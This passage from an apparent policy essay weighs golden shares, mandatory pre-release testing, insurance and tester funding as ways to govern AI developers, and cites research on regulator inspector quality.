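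If a law already required such tests, a golden share would add little when a model is released. Amodei's proposal, modelled on aircraft certification, would cover every developer whose models exceed a threshold of computing power, and would let the government block or reverse a release. A golden share covers only the companies that have issued one, but it could also apply to a company's internal use of a model, which a law limited to releases would not cover.

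Required testing before release also works on a company that couldn't pay for a disaster, because the company must pass the tests however few assets it has. Testing therefore addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly than any share of profit does. Shavell points out that regulators may set the wrong standard, and that a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the danger that remains. An insurer could charge for that danger and use the test results to set the premium.

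The quality of the testers matters as well. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American regulators tended to send less experienced inspectors to nuclear plants far from their regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points, which the researchers estimate would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue.

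Governments struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay, and Faivre and Cen suggest using an AI tax to pay for oversight. A public share could therefore make AI safer by paying for good testers, even if it didn't change the developer's incentives. But if the testers' budget rose with developers' profits, the testers would have the same interest in quick releases as a treasury or a public fund. A fixed fee for each model, payable whether or not the model passed, would avoid that.
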